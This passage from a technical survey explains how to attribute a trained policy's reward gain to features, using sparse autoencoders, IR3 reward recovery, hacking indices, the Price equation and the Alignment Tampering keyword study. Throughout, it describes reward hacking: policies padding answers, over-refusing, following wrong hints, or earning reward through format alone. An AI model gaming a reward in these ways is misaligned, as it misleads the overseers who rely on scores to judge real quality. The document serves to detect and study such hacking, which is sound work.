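Here $\bar h_0$ and $\bar h_1$ are the mean activations for the starting and trained policies. The identity holds exactly, however complicated the rest of the network is, as long as $h$ is the vector that enters the score head, after any final normalisation. Applying it takes one pass through the reward model per response.

The dot product is a sum over coordinates, so the gain already splits into 4,096 terms in a typical 8-billion-parameter model. These terms are hard to interpret because a network usually spreads each concept over many coordinates and uses each coordinate for many concepts. The split also depends on the choice of axes. For example, if two coordinates each have a weight of 1 and their mean activations each rise by 0.5, each contributes 0.5 to a total gain of 1. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the weights become $\sqrt2$ and 0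 and the rises become $1/\sqrt2$ and 0, so the first coordinate now contributes the entire gain of 1.

### From coordinates to features

A sparse autoencoder replaces the coordinates with a longer list of directions that are easier to interpret. It encodes each activation vector as a set of feature strengths $f_i$, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction $d_i$ per active feature. Training minimises the difference between the original and the rebuilt vector. Writing $\varepsilon$ for what the autoencoder fails to rebuild,

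$$h=\sum_i f_i\,d_i+b_{\text{dec}}+\varepsilon$$

and substituting this into the identity gives

$$G=\sum_i (w\cdot d_i)\,\big(\bar f_i^{\,1}-\bar f_i^{\,0}\big)+w\cdot(\bar\varepsilon_1-\bar\varepsilon_0)$$

Each feature's contribution is its reward weight, $w\cdot d_i$, times the change in its mean strength. The last term is the reconstruction error, which plays the part of the remainder. Suppose a gain of 0.90 involves three features:

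| | Reward weight | Mean strength before | Mean strength after | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists and headings | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Confident detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Apologetic refusal | −1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Reconstruction error | | | | 0.08 |
| Total | | | | 0.90 |

Refusals contribute to the gain because the reward model penalises them and the trained policy writes fewer.

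The formula resembles the regression split, but the reward weights come from the reward model itself, so correlation between features in the sample can't distort them. The size of the error term needs checking, because an autoencoder can reconstruct 95% of the variation in the activations and still miss much of the gain, which depends only on the component along $w$. An autoencoder trained only on the starting policy's responses may also have no feature for a behavior the policy learned in training, in which case the reward for that behavior goes into the error term. Training the autoencoder on responses from both policies makes this less likely.

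### Building the score from features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, removed the error term by making the features part of the reward model. Their model, SARM, takes two stages of training. They first trained an autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using 50 million passages of web text and only the activation at the end of each passage, where they expected the broad meaning to be. For the 8-billion-parameter version this gave 65,536 features, at most 192 of them active at once. They then discarded the layers above the middle, froze the autoencoder's encoder, and trained the remaining layers and a weight $v_i$ for each feature on ordinary preference pairs. The score is

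$$r(x,y)=\sum_i v_i\,f_i(x,y)$$

The score never uses the rebuilt vector, so the feature contributions $v_i(\bar f_i^{\,1}-\bar f_i^{\,0})$ add up to the whole gain.

The restriction did not reduce accuracy. The larger SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, against 71.8 for a Skywork model built on a full 8-billion-parameter network and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the features learned from web text did contribute to accuracy. GPT-4o named the features from passages that activated them. One with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, while another with a negative weight responds to harmful advice. Zhang and colleagues tested SARM on existing responses, so we don't yet know how well its features would divide a trained policy's gain. Developers also have to choose SARM before training begins,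 because it cannot explain a gain under another reward model.

### Attributing an existing score

Nadaf's *reward-lens* is a software library for existing reward models. It computes the reward weights $w\cdot d_i$ and can train the autoencoder, but Nadaf lists a full decomposition of a real model's score by feature as future work. The tests so far split the score by layer instead. A transformer's final activation vector, before normalisation, is the sum of what each attention and feed-forward layer adds to it, so projecting each addition onto $w$ gives that layer's contribution to the score.

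Nadaf compared this split with activation patching, which swaps one layer's output between the preferred and the rejected response and measures the change in score. Layers with larger shares of the score did not tend to have larger effects when swapped. Across 64 layers, the average rank correlation between share and effect was −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork example, the last feed-forward layer had the largest share, 5.60 points, but swapping it had almost no effect, while swapping the first feed-forward layer changed the score by 30.31. The experiment covered only three preference pairs per model, so the exact correlations mean little.

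The disagreement arises because the first layer writes little along $w$ directly, but every later layer builds on its output. The same can happen with features. A "headings" feature may contribute 0.1 to the gain and an "organised answer" feature 0.3, although deleting the headings from the text would weaken both. A feature's contribution is its term in the final sum, which can be larger or smaller than the change in reward from removing the feature.

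### IR3: recovering a reward from the policy's behaviour

Outside auditors can often sample a model before and after training but have no access to its reward model. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to reconstruct the reward from those samples and then split the reconstruction into features.

They start from the form of the ideal solution to KL-penalised training. If the trained policy $\pi_1$ is the best possible one for reward $r$ and penalty $\tau$, then

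$$\pi_1(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{r(x,y)}{\tau}=\log\frac{\pi_1(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating $Z(x)$ would require summing over every possible response, so the method turns the problem into a guessing game. For each prompt, a new network $R$ sees one response from the trained policy and four from the starting policy, and learns to pick out the trained one. It assigns response $i$ the probability

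$$\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

By Bayes' rule, the correct probability is proportional to $\pi_1(y_i\mid x)/\pi_0(y_i\mid x)$. $Z(x)$ cancels because it is the same for all five responses. The best possible network therefore returns the logarithm of that ratio, plus an arbitrary constant for each prompt. If training made one response three times as probable and left another's probability unchanged, their recovered scores differ by $\log 3\approx 1.1$.

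Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction on five reward models whose scores they knew, using Llama-2-7B as the starting policy and contrasts from 50,000 prompts. The rank correlation between recovered and true scores was 0.81 to 0.89, and the two scores ranked 84% to 88% of pairs in the same order. Policies trained from scratch on the recovered reward won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the original trained policies, where 50% would mean the judge could not tell them apart.

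These are good results, but the recovered reward measures something slightly different from what training paid for. When the network is perfect, the difference between the two policies' mean recovered scores is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_0)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_1)$$

This measures how far the policy moved, and it is positive whenever the policy changed, even if its true reward did not. Real training also stops short of the ideal solution, so a habit the policy acquired by accident would receive recovered reward just as a rewarded habit does.

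The next stage trains a sparse autoencoder on the vector that enters the recovered reward's score head. Its training loss adds a penalty for errors along $w$, which keeps the error term in the split small. Feature $i$ contributes $c_i(x,y)=(w\cdot d_i)\,f_i(x,y)$ to a response's score.

To find the features behind reward hacking, the method needs a set of known hacked examples, meaning responses that scored well but behaved badly. Let $\bar H_i$ be the average of $c_i$ over these examples. A high value is not enough, because a feature such as helpfulness may add a lot to every response. The hacking index therefore compares it with the feature's usual contribution:

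$$H_i=\frac{\bar H_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of $c_i$ over the general set of responses. The method flags a feature if $\bar H_i$ is positive and $H_i$ is above 2.0. With invented numbers:

| | Mean on hacked examples | Usual mean | Standard deviation | Index | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question directly | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 | No |
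| Restates the question | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.5 | Yes |

A permutation test checks whether features could have been flagged by chance. It draws about 1,000 random samples of ordinary responses, each as large as the hacked set, and counts how often a sample's index is at least as high as the real one. It then corrects for testing thousands of features at once. The threshold of 2.0 is far stricter than this test. The index is measured in standard deviations of single responses, and an average over 100 examples varies only a tenth as much. With that many examples, an index of 0.3 would already be three standard errors above normal, so the permutation test adds little for features that have cleared 2.0.

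In one setting, the policy had learned to write long answers, and the method flagged 22 features. GPT-4o's descriptions of them fell into four groups: verbose elaboration (8 features), restatement (6), needless caveats (5) and padding with lists (3). In another, the policy had become too cautious, and the method flagged 19 features, which covered refusal templates, hedging and stock safety phrases.

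Beigi and colleagues then used the total contribution of the flagged features to detect hacked responses. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a random hacked response ranks above a random normal one (0.5 is guessing):

| Setting | Flagged features | Reward score alone | Simple rule for that setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic over-optimisation | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Long answers | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
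| Excessive caution | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The advantage over a simple rule is large except for long answers, where counting words already reveals much of the problem.

The method requires roughly 100 to 500 labelled hacks, so it suits known kinds of hacking better than new ones. It also compares hacked examples, which all have high scores, with a general set that has scores of every size. This raises the index of any feature that is common in high-scoring responses, including features of good answers. Comparing the hacked examples with sound responses that earned the same score would remove this effect, much as matching on gold reward did in the search for features.

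A feature with a high hacking index may also contribute little to the gain, because it may be rare in the trained policy's responses. To attribute the gain, the analyst should apply the autoencoder to both policies' responses and take the difference in each feature's mean contribution, as in the three-feature example. The index is more useful afterwards, for deciding which of the large contributions are suspicious.

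### Changing a feature inside the reward model

Reading a contribution off the final sum involves no intervention, so it can't show how the score would respond if the feature changed. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) changed features directly. Its reward models score each step of a mathematical solution and guide a search for the best solution. The policies were never trained, so there was no gain to divide, but the technique also applies to trained policies.

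One method trains autoencoders on the reward models' layers and labels reasoning steps as hacked if they are wrong but score highly. It uses a t-test to compare each feature's mean strength in hacked steps with its mean strength in all other steps, and keeps features with an absolute t-statistic above 4. It then sets each of these features to a series of values, runs the rest of the reward model each time, and averages the scores, weighting each by how common its value is in the data. A step therefore gets the same credit for a feature whether or not the step contains that feature.

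Adjusting the selected features lowered the scores of hacked steps by about 0.04 on average and barely changed those of normal steps, while adjusting random features did almost nothing. The selected features therefore affected the score, at least on steps of this kind. Using the adjusted scores to guide the search raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on the MATH benchmark and from 77.9% to 79.5% on the easier GSM8K.

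Unlike the index in IR3, a t-statistic grows with sample size. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations gives a t-statistic of about 7 when each group has 10,000 steps, so a fixed threshold of 4 can select features with trivial effects. The comparison group also includes low-scoring steps, which again allows features that merely accompany high scores to be selected.

An analyst could estimate a feature's contribution to a policy's gain by fixing the feature at one reference value in the reward model's activations for both policies' responses, then measuring how much of the gain disappears. This has the same weakness as deleting the feature from the text, because the altered activations may be unlike any that real text produces.

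### What the features really measure

These methods use only arithmetic until the naming step, when a language model reads a few passages for each feature and guesses what they have in common. SARM has a feature labelled "Ethical considerations" with a positive weight. One of the three passages printed with it is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If a policy learned to end every answer with that line, this feature could rise, and the report would list the gain under "Ethical considerations".

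Nadaf's results contain a similar puzzle. The direction labeled "verbosity" in the library points along the Skywork model's reward weights, and adding it to the activations raised the score. But when Nadaf gave the same model longer and shorter versions of three answers, it scored the shorter ones higher. Both the confidence and hedging directions also raised the score, though they are near opposites. Three pairs are too few to show that the model generally scores shorter answers higher. Even so, the directions may reflect some general property of polished text rather than the attributes they are named for. A label is safer to rely on if it also predicts how the score changes when someone adds the named attribute to new responses or removes it.

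Autoencoders can also spread one concept over several features, as with the eight features for verbose elaboration in IR3. Suppose each of the eight contributes 0.03 to the gain and a single accuracy feature contributes 0.10. Ranking by feature puts accuracy first, although verbosity contributed 0.24 in total. Grouping features before ranking them avoids this error, and the analyst should choose the groups before looking at the contributions. A larger autoencoder tends to split concepts more finely, so the number of contributing features does not measure how concentrated the gain is.

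A feature set that cleanly separates two groups of responses may still be detecting something trivial. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on a language model's activations for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions. Its features lie outside the reward model, so they have no reward weights. The two groups did not separate when all 16,384 features were used (silhouette score 0.005). When they kept only the features that best distinguished the groups, the score rose to 0.79.

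These features may reflect format and length rather than good reasoning. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones, and the high-reward solutions were also much longer. A classifier given only the length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a boxed answer reached an AUROC of 0.70. A classifier based on word and phrase counts reached 0.83, or 0.75 on held-out solutions. Features from an autoencoder trained on general text did not separate the high-reward solutions from the low-reward ones, even after the same kind of selection.

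Nagilla and colleagues' conclusion that the features mostly detect whether a solution is complete goes slightly beyond their results. The result for the three cues varied widely between test splits (±0.20), and the word-based classifier still reached 0.83 without digits or answer-formatting words, so completeness was not the only difference in the text. The experiment firmly shows that a high separation score after choosing the best features is not evidence of reasoning, because the choice itself produces much of the separation.

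The same confound can affect the attribution of a policy's gain. Many reward models compute the score from the activation at a response's last token. If the length limit cuts off more of one policy's responses, that activation will differ between the policies for a reason unrelated to answer quality, and features of finished text will appear to contribute to the gain. Repeating the split on only the prompts where both policies finished their responses shows how much of that contribution remains.

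## Telling features that earned reward from features that rose alongside them

Reinforcement learning rewards whole responses. When a response scores well, training makes everything in it more likely, including parts that added nothing to the score. A feature can therefore become much more common without raising the score, and an attribution can easily credit it with reward that came from another feature.

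### Why a feature moves

Consider one small training step that multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta\,r(x,y)}$$

When the step size $\eta$ is small, this factor is close to $1+\eta\,(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))$, where $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's mean score on the prompt. Responses above the mean gain probability and the others lose it. Averaging feature $\phi_k$ under the new probabilities and subtracting its old average gives the feature shift:

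$$\Delta_k\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[\phi_k(y)\,(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))\big]=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(\phi_k,r)\big]$$

Here $\mathrm{Cov}_x$ is the covariance among the policy's responses to one prompt. It excludes differences between prompts because the policy doesn't affect which prompts it gets. If coding prompts get longer answers and higher scores than chat prompts, that difference doesn't make the policy's answers longer.

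The ideal result of KL-penalised training, which IR3 also starts from, leads to the same form. That policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$, which is the single step again with $1/\tau$ in place of $\eta$. If rewards vary little compared with $\tau$, the same argument applies, and both cases fit one law:

$$\Delta_k\approx\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(\phi_k,r)\big]$$

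Early in training, $\kappa$ is about $\eta$ times the number of steps, and at the ideal solution it is $1/\tau$. Real runs seem to stop somewhere in between. Wang, Zhang and colleagues edited reward models partway through training and measured how far the policy's features moved in response. With $\tau=0.005$, the ideal $\kappa$ is 200, but after 200 steps the fitted values for three features were between 41 and 49. In further runs with different penalties, the initial speed of the response hardly depended on $\tau$, and the response levelled off below the ideal.

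### Two features, one price

Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 within prompts and a correlation of 0.6. The reward model adds one point per unit of the first and nothing for the second, so the covariances with reward are 1 and 0.6. With $\kappa=0.5$:

| | Price | Covariance with reward | Shift | True contribution | Contribution from a regression on this feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
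| First feature | 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second feature | 0 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.18 |

The second feature rises 60% as much as the first but adds nothing to the reward. A regression on the second feature alone still gives it a coefficient of 0.6. Multiplying that by its shift of 0.30 attributes 0.18 to it, or 36% of the gain. This false share is the square of the correlation, because the correlation scales both the coefficient and the shift. At a correlation of 0.9, it would be 81%.

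A regression on both features would recover the correct coefficients, 1 for the first and 0 for the second, but only if the analyst had thought to include the first. Deleting the second feature from the text and scoring the text again gives the correct value of 0 for that feature even if the analyst never listed the first, as long as the deletion leaves the first unchanged.

A feature can also fall for reasons unrelated to its own reward weight. If the correlation changes to −0.6 and the second feature has a reward weight of 0.2, its covariance with reward is $0.2-0.6=-0.4$, so it falls by 0.20 even though the reward model gives points for it. Its contribution is −0.04, and the first feature's is 0.44. An analyst looking only at the shifts might conclude that the reward model penalised the second feature.

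### Selection and transmission

The covariance law is approximate, partly because a language model uses the same parameters for every response and cannot adjust each probability separately. An exact equation exists, and Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for any training step. Let $\omega=\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)/\pi_t(y\mid x)$ be the factor by which a response's probability changed, and let $s_t$ be the measured level of a feature in that response at step $t$. The feature's new mean is the old policy's average of $\omega\,s_{t+1}$. Since the average of $\omega$ is 1, subtracting the old mean gives

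$$\Delta=\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s_t)}_{\text{selection}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\omega\,(s_{t+1}-s_t)\big]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Suppose a policy writes two responses equally often, with feature levels of 0 and 1. One step changes their probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6, and the measured level of each response rises by 0.05. The mean rises from 0.50 to 0.65. Selection (the change in probabilities) accounts for 0.10 of the increase, and transmission (the change in levels) accounts for 0.05.

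Transmission is zero when an analyst measures a feature in the text with a fixed detector, because a given response has, for example, the same number of headers whichever checkpoint wrote it. It is also zero for features in the activations of a frozen reward model. It can matter when the analyst reads features from the policy's activations, which training changes, or revises a detector between checkpoints.

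A positive selection term means that the update made a feature more common, but it doesn't show whether the cause was reward, what the model learned on other prompts, or chance. The covariance law attributes the change to reward, but it is only approximate.

Soubki and colleagues simulated a policy to show that training can select for or against a feature that the reward ignores. The simulation had 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Every answer had a hidden quality, which alone determined its chance of being rewarded, and either had or lacked an irrelevant trait. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative, an effect they call hitchhiking. The summed selection terms matched the change in the trait's frequency exactly, but an identity guarantees that match, so the informative result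 is that the direction of change depended on the correlation.

### Learning to follow wrong hints

The same researchers then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Each question came with a hint, such as a user's remark that their guess was B. Only a correct answer earned reward. The researchers trained separate copies of the model with hints that were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and one group without hints.

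To measure how much the hints influenced each copy, the researchers showed it 512 other questions, each with two different wrong hints. They recorded how much more often the copy chose a wrong option when the hint named it than when the hint named another wrong option. This measure is 0 for a copy that ignores hints and 1 for a copy that always follows them.

Copies trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint, while copies trained with less accurate hints, or none, followed almost none. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so it makes sense that copies trained with such hints learned to ignore them.

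"Hitchhiking" doesn't quite fit this result, because copying hints probably did earn reward during training. When a model can't work out the answer, copying a hint that is right half the time doubles its chance of reward compared with guessing. Copying was useless only on the test questions, where every hint was wrong.

To explain a shift, an analyst needs to measure the covariance on the training prompts, even though held-out prompts are better for measuring the gain. On those test questions, choosing the hinted option always scores 0, so its covariance with reward cannot be positive, and the covariance law would predict a fall. The habit rose because the model had learned it on the training prompts and carried it over.

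The summed selection terms came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. Calculating them requires the updated model's probabilities, so no one could have used them as an advance warning. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe the equation as accounting rather than forecasting.

### A keyword that rose despite a negative price

A feature can even rise when it lowers the score. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model so that, on prompts containing "can you", it wrote both helpful, safe answers that kept mentioning "AI" and poor or harmful answers that never did. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, and they trained a reward model on those rankings. Training the policy with PPO against this reward model raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 19% to 100%, and best-of-16 sampling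 raised it from 20% to 60%.

The keyword earned some of that reward itself. When the researchers wrote pairs of answers with similar content, the reward model scored the version with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time. GPT-4.1 chose the version without the keyword in 79.4% of similar comparisons. In training pairs where only one answer contained the word, that answer was nearly always the preferred one, so the reward model learned to reward the word as well as the quality of the answer.

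The more revealing test used four reward models from other developers, which had never seen these rankings. The table gives the difference in mean score between answers with the keyword and answers without it, first in pairs with similar content and then among the answers that the policy actually wrote:

| Reward model | Similar content | Policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | −4.52 | +31.06 |
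| SARM | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| URM | −1.57 | +6.54 |
| QRM | −0.36 | +1.02 |

All four models gave lower scores to answers with the keyword than to otherwise similar answers without it. But among the policy's answers, those with the keyword scored higher because they were much better answers. Best-of-n sampling with any of the four models therefore made the keyword more common as n grew.

Suppose selection with Skywork-Reward raised the keyword's share by 40 percentage points. Multiplying that increase by the first column gives a contribution of about −1.8 points, so the gain would have been larger without the word. Multiplying it by the second column gives +12.4 points, all of which is due to the quality of the answers rather than the keyword. The −1.8 is only a rough estimate, since another language model wrote the similar pairs and the keyword may affect the score differently in the policy's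 own answers.

Hahm and colleagues also varied the link between the keyword and quality. When answers with the keyword were only slightly better than those without it, best-of-16 still raised the share of answers with the keyword from 11.0% to 33.2%. When they were about equally good, the share did not rise. They also trained two ordinary models, whose answers showed no such link, against a reward model that favoured the keyword. The share rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. Either a reward for the feature itself or a correlation with quality can therefore be enough to make a feature more common.

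The experiment exaggerates the problem, because the researchers deliberately ensured that answers lacking the keyword were bad. They leave open whether such strong links arise in ordinary training. They also tested the four outside reward models only with best-of-n, though the covariance law gives no reason to expect the opposite result from reinforcement learning.

### Forecasting shifts from prices and from covariance

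If features shift because they covary with reward, an analyst should be able to predict a shift before training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing how strongly a reward model favoured four features and observing what policies did. The features were headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of resources. For each one, they made about 600 training pairs, each matching a response with a copy that had the feature deleted. They then changed the labels on these pairs so that a retrained reward model would favour the feature more or less strongly than before. They also trained a placebo reward model on the same pairs, with labels that preserved the original strength of preference.

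Eight edited reward models, each with a different combination of prices, and the placebo then trained policies from six starting points for 200 steps each, making 54 runs. Before any of these runs, the researchers sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every starting policy. They used these to make two forecasts of how each feature would move relative to the placebo:

$$\text{from covariance: }\;\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(\phi_k,\;r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})\big],\qquad \text{from prices: }\;\kappa\sum_j \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(\phi_k,\phi_j)\big]\,\Delta p_j$$

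Here $\Delta p_j$ is the change in the price of feature $j$, measured by deletion. The forecasts agree if the edit changes the reward only through the listed features, and each unit of a feature always adds the same amount. Under two of the edits, responses grew until 30% and 48% of them hit the length limit, and a rule fixed in advance excluded those edits from the main analysis. For the other six, the forecasts explained the following shares of the change by steps 160–200:

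| | Covariance | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three | 82% | 50% |

Both forecasts got the direction right in all 20 cases where the prediction had the same sign for every starting policy. The percentages slightly overstate the forecasts' accuracy, because the researchers fitted $\kappa$ for each feature after the runs. In a later test, they kept those constants and replaced the reward model with three ordinary ones, all trained on more data. The covariance forecast still explained 66% of the change.

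For headers, the forecast based on deletion effects (the change in score when a rule deletes a feature) did better than the covariance forecast, so nearly all of its disadvantage comes from length. No rule can delete length cleanly, so length had no measured deletion effect, and the forecast could predict longer answers only through their correlation with the four features that had one. Reward models with a larger deletion effect for headers also tended to give higher scores to the longer responses that contained them. The covariance forecast includes this tendency because it uses the full change in score.

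The runs also include a direct case of one feature raising another. Increasing the reward for headers raised the number of list markers by 0.27 standard deviations over steps 20–30, but increasing the reward for list markers reduced the number of headers by 0.12. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the two play the same role in the reward model's scoring, as the joint deletions showed. Both effects had faded by step 200.

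Predicting how much a feature will shift therefore does little to show how much reward it earned. Covariance predicted most of the change in length, and it could have done so whether the reward model favoured length itself or only what longer answers contained. A feature's contribution still depends on how much the reward model's score changes when that feature alone changes.

### Attributions made early in a run

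The same experiment shows that the first steps of training can be misleading. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also forecast each edit's effect on rent, the part of the reward that gold reward does not match, by substituting rent for the feature in the covariance formula. The forecast ranked the six edits almost correctly over steps 20–30, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but by steps 160–200 the correlation was −0.77.

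One of the edits lowered the reward for headers and raised the reward for list markers, among other changes. Its rent was the lowest of the six over steps 20–30, at 0.03 standard deviations below the placebo, but the highest by the end, at 0.23 above. The ranking by observed rent also reversed between step 25 and step 200, so a better forecast would not have helped. Six edits are few for a rank correlation, but the late correlation was negative for every starting policy, and the reversal recurred with a second training algorithm.

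Most of the late change happened outside the measured features. By step 200, rent had risen by 0.118 standard deviations on average. The observed changes in length and the four features, valued at their rates from the start of the runs, implied a fall of 0.011. An attribution based on those features would therefore have assigned the entire rise to the remainder.

The researchers' exploratory explanation is that rent rose most where the policy had moved furthest from its starting point, mainly after cuts in the reward for headers. In a follow-up experiment, policies again moved further after such a cut, but gold reward did not consistently fall as the distance grew, so distance is at best part of the explanation. The forecasts also kept their order to step 200 for the three ordinary replacements, none of which cut the reward for headers. Some early rankings therefore last, but the first 30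 steps can't be used to predict which ones.

The covariance changes as the policy does. In the follow-up, the researchers measured it again after 400 steps. Where they had reduced the reward for formatting, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled under a strong KL penalty. Under a weaker penalty, the incentive had reversed, and the edited reward model now favoured formatting relative to the placebo.

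Features also change at different times during training. Soubki and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on school mathematics and followed 15 features from a sparse autoencoder. Those that correlated with correct answers at the start rose, but most of the change happened within the first three to five of the 20 updates, while accuracy kept improving afterward. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that about 86% of the total rise in their model's features occurred within the first 50 training steps. Formatting features accounted for most of this early rise, and features related to reasoning changed later.

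Suppose a run gains 0.4 points in its first 50 steps, with formatting contributing 0.30. It gains another 0.6 in the next 150 steps, with formatting contributing 0.05. Formatting then accounts for 75% of the gain at step 50 but 35% over the whole run. Both figures are correct, so an analyst who reports an early attribution should state which steps it covers. To explain the full gain, the analyst can split the run at checkpoints, as with matched groups, and measure again in each interval how much a unit of each feature adds to the score.

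### Features that track the reward curve

Du and colleagues' study shows why a feature's rise alongside the reward across checkpoints does not establish that it contributed to the reward. They trained one sparse autoencoder on activations pooled from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and its later checkpoints, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout. They then compared each feature's mean activation with the training reward across 13 checkpoints. A feature for paragraph breaks had a rank correlation of 0.93 with reward, one for the start of new reasoning steps had 0.92, and one for line breaks had 0.88.

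The two-feature example shows that a feature's correlation with reward over training is weak evidence that it earned reward. Both features and the gain rise in proportion to $\kappa$, so both features correlate perfectly with reward, although one of them earns nothing. Any quantity that rises steadily, including the step number, would do the same.

In this study the reward rule is known. It gave a point if the answer was numerically correct and appeared inside answer tags or a box. Paragraph breaks could not earn anything directly, and could only have helped by making a correct or properly wrapped answer more likely. The rule also allows a direct attribution:

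| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, ignoring the wrapper | 27.5% | 30.8% |
| Has the wrapper | 9.2% | 53.3% |
| Correct and wrapped | 5.0% | 17.5% |

Du and colleagues note that the last row is roughly the product of the other two. That product rises by 13.9 percentage points. Averaging over the order in which the two factors change, as with the joint deletions, assigns 12.9 of those points to the wrapper and 1.0 to correctness, so nearly all of the reward gain came from presenting answers in the required form.

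Du and colleagues also intervened on the untrained model, adding to its activations the directions of the features that had risen most. At the best strength, 60.0% of its answers had the wrapper and 19.2% earned the reward, about the same as after training. Random directions did not have this effect. The features can therefore produce the rewarded form as a group, but adding them all at once doesn't show which ones were needed. A feature for paragraph breaks, for example, could have risen without contributing.

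Removing features from the trained model gave different results. Removing a small set associated with arithmetic lowered accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a separate set of formatting features changed it by less than one point. Formatting may still have earned reward, because the accuracy measure ignored the wrapper. Adding the arithmetic set to the untrained model recovered only about 6 of the roughly 34 points gained in training. The researchers think the trained model has to keep these features active throughout an answer, which a fixed addition does not achieve.

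Removing a feature is the more relevant test for a reward gain, because it estimates how the trained policy would have scored without that feature. The test must measure the reward itself, which here is the share of answers that are both correct and wrapped.

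## Judging whether a concentrated gain is over-optimisation

In the mathematics run that Du and colleagues studied, the answer wrapper accounted for 12.9 of the 13.9 percentage points of reward gained. The model may have just learned the required format, since the reward rule required the wrapper and the untrained model usually left it out, even though such a lopsided split looks like reward hacking. Attribution measures only how much each feature contributed to the reward gain. To tell hacking from improvement, an analyst also needs to know whether the feature made the answers better.

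### Stating how concentrated a gain is

The plainest statement gives the share of the gain that came from the largest one to three features, together with the remainder. "Formatting contributed 60%, and 25% is unexplained" is enough for most purposes. To summarise a whole list in one number, an analyst can take the inverse of the sum of squared shares:

$$N=\frac{1}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

Here $s_j$ is feature $j$'s share of the total contribution of the listed features. Five features with equal shares give $N=5$. Shares of 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% give about 2.4, which means the gain is about as concentrated as one split equally between two or three features.

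The formula works only if the shares add up to 1 and none is negative. If three features contribute 80%, 60% and −40% of a gain, the shares add up to 100%, but $N$ is 0.86, and a gain cannot come from less than one feature. In such cases it is better to list the contributions in reward units. The losses from deleting one feature at a time don't suit the formula either, because they overlap.

Any measure of concentration depends on the feature list. Merging headers, bold text and bullets into one "formatting" feature raises the largest share of the gain even though the responses are the same, so comparing two runs requires using the same list for both. The part of the gain that no listed feature explains should be left out of the measure, because counting it as one feature would make a mixture of unknown features look like a single large one.

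Nadaf leaves open whether a few autoencoder features account for most of the variation in a reward model's scores. Even if they do, a particular policy's gain could still be spread across many features, because the gain also depends on which features training changed.

### Four explanations of a concentrated gain

A single feature can dominate a gain for at least four reasons:

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
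|---|---|---|
| The reward model over-rewards the feature | Delete the feature and score the text with both the proxy and a gold reward | The proxy score falls much more than the gold score |
| The feature improves the answers | The same deletion | Both scores fall by similar amounts |
| The starting policy lacked the feature | Ask the starting policy for the feature in the prompt | The prompt alone produces much of the gain |
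| The feature list is too short | Add related features to the list and repeat the attribution | The feature's share shrinks and the new features take it over |

More than one of these explanations can be true. If the starting policy lacked a feature, that explains why the feature shift was large, but the reward model may still over-reward the feature. The deletion test is therefore necessary even when a prompt reproduces the gain.

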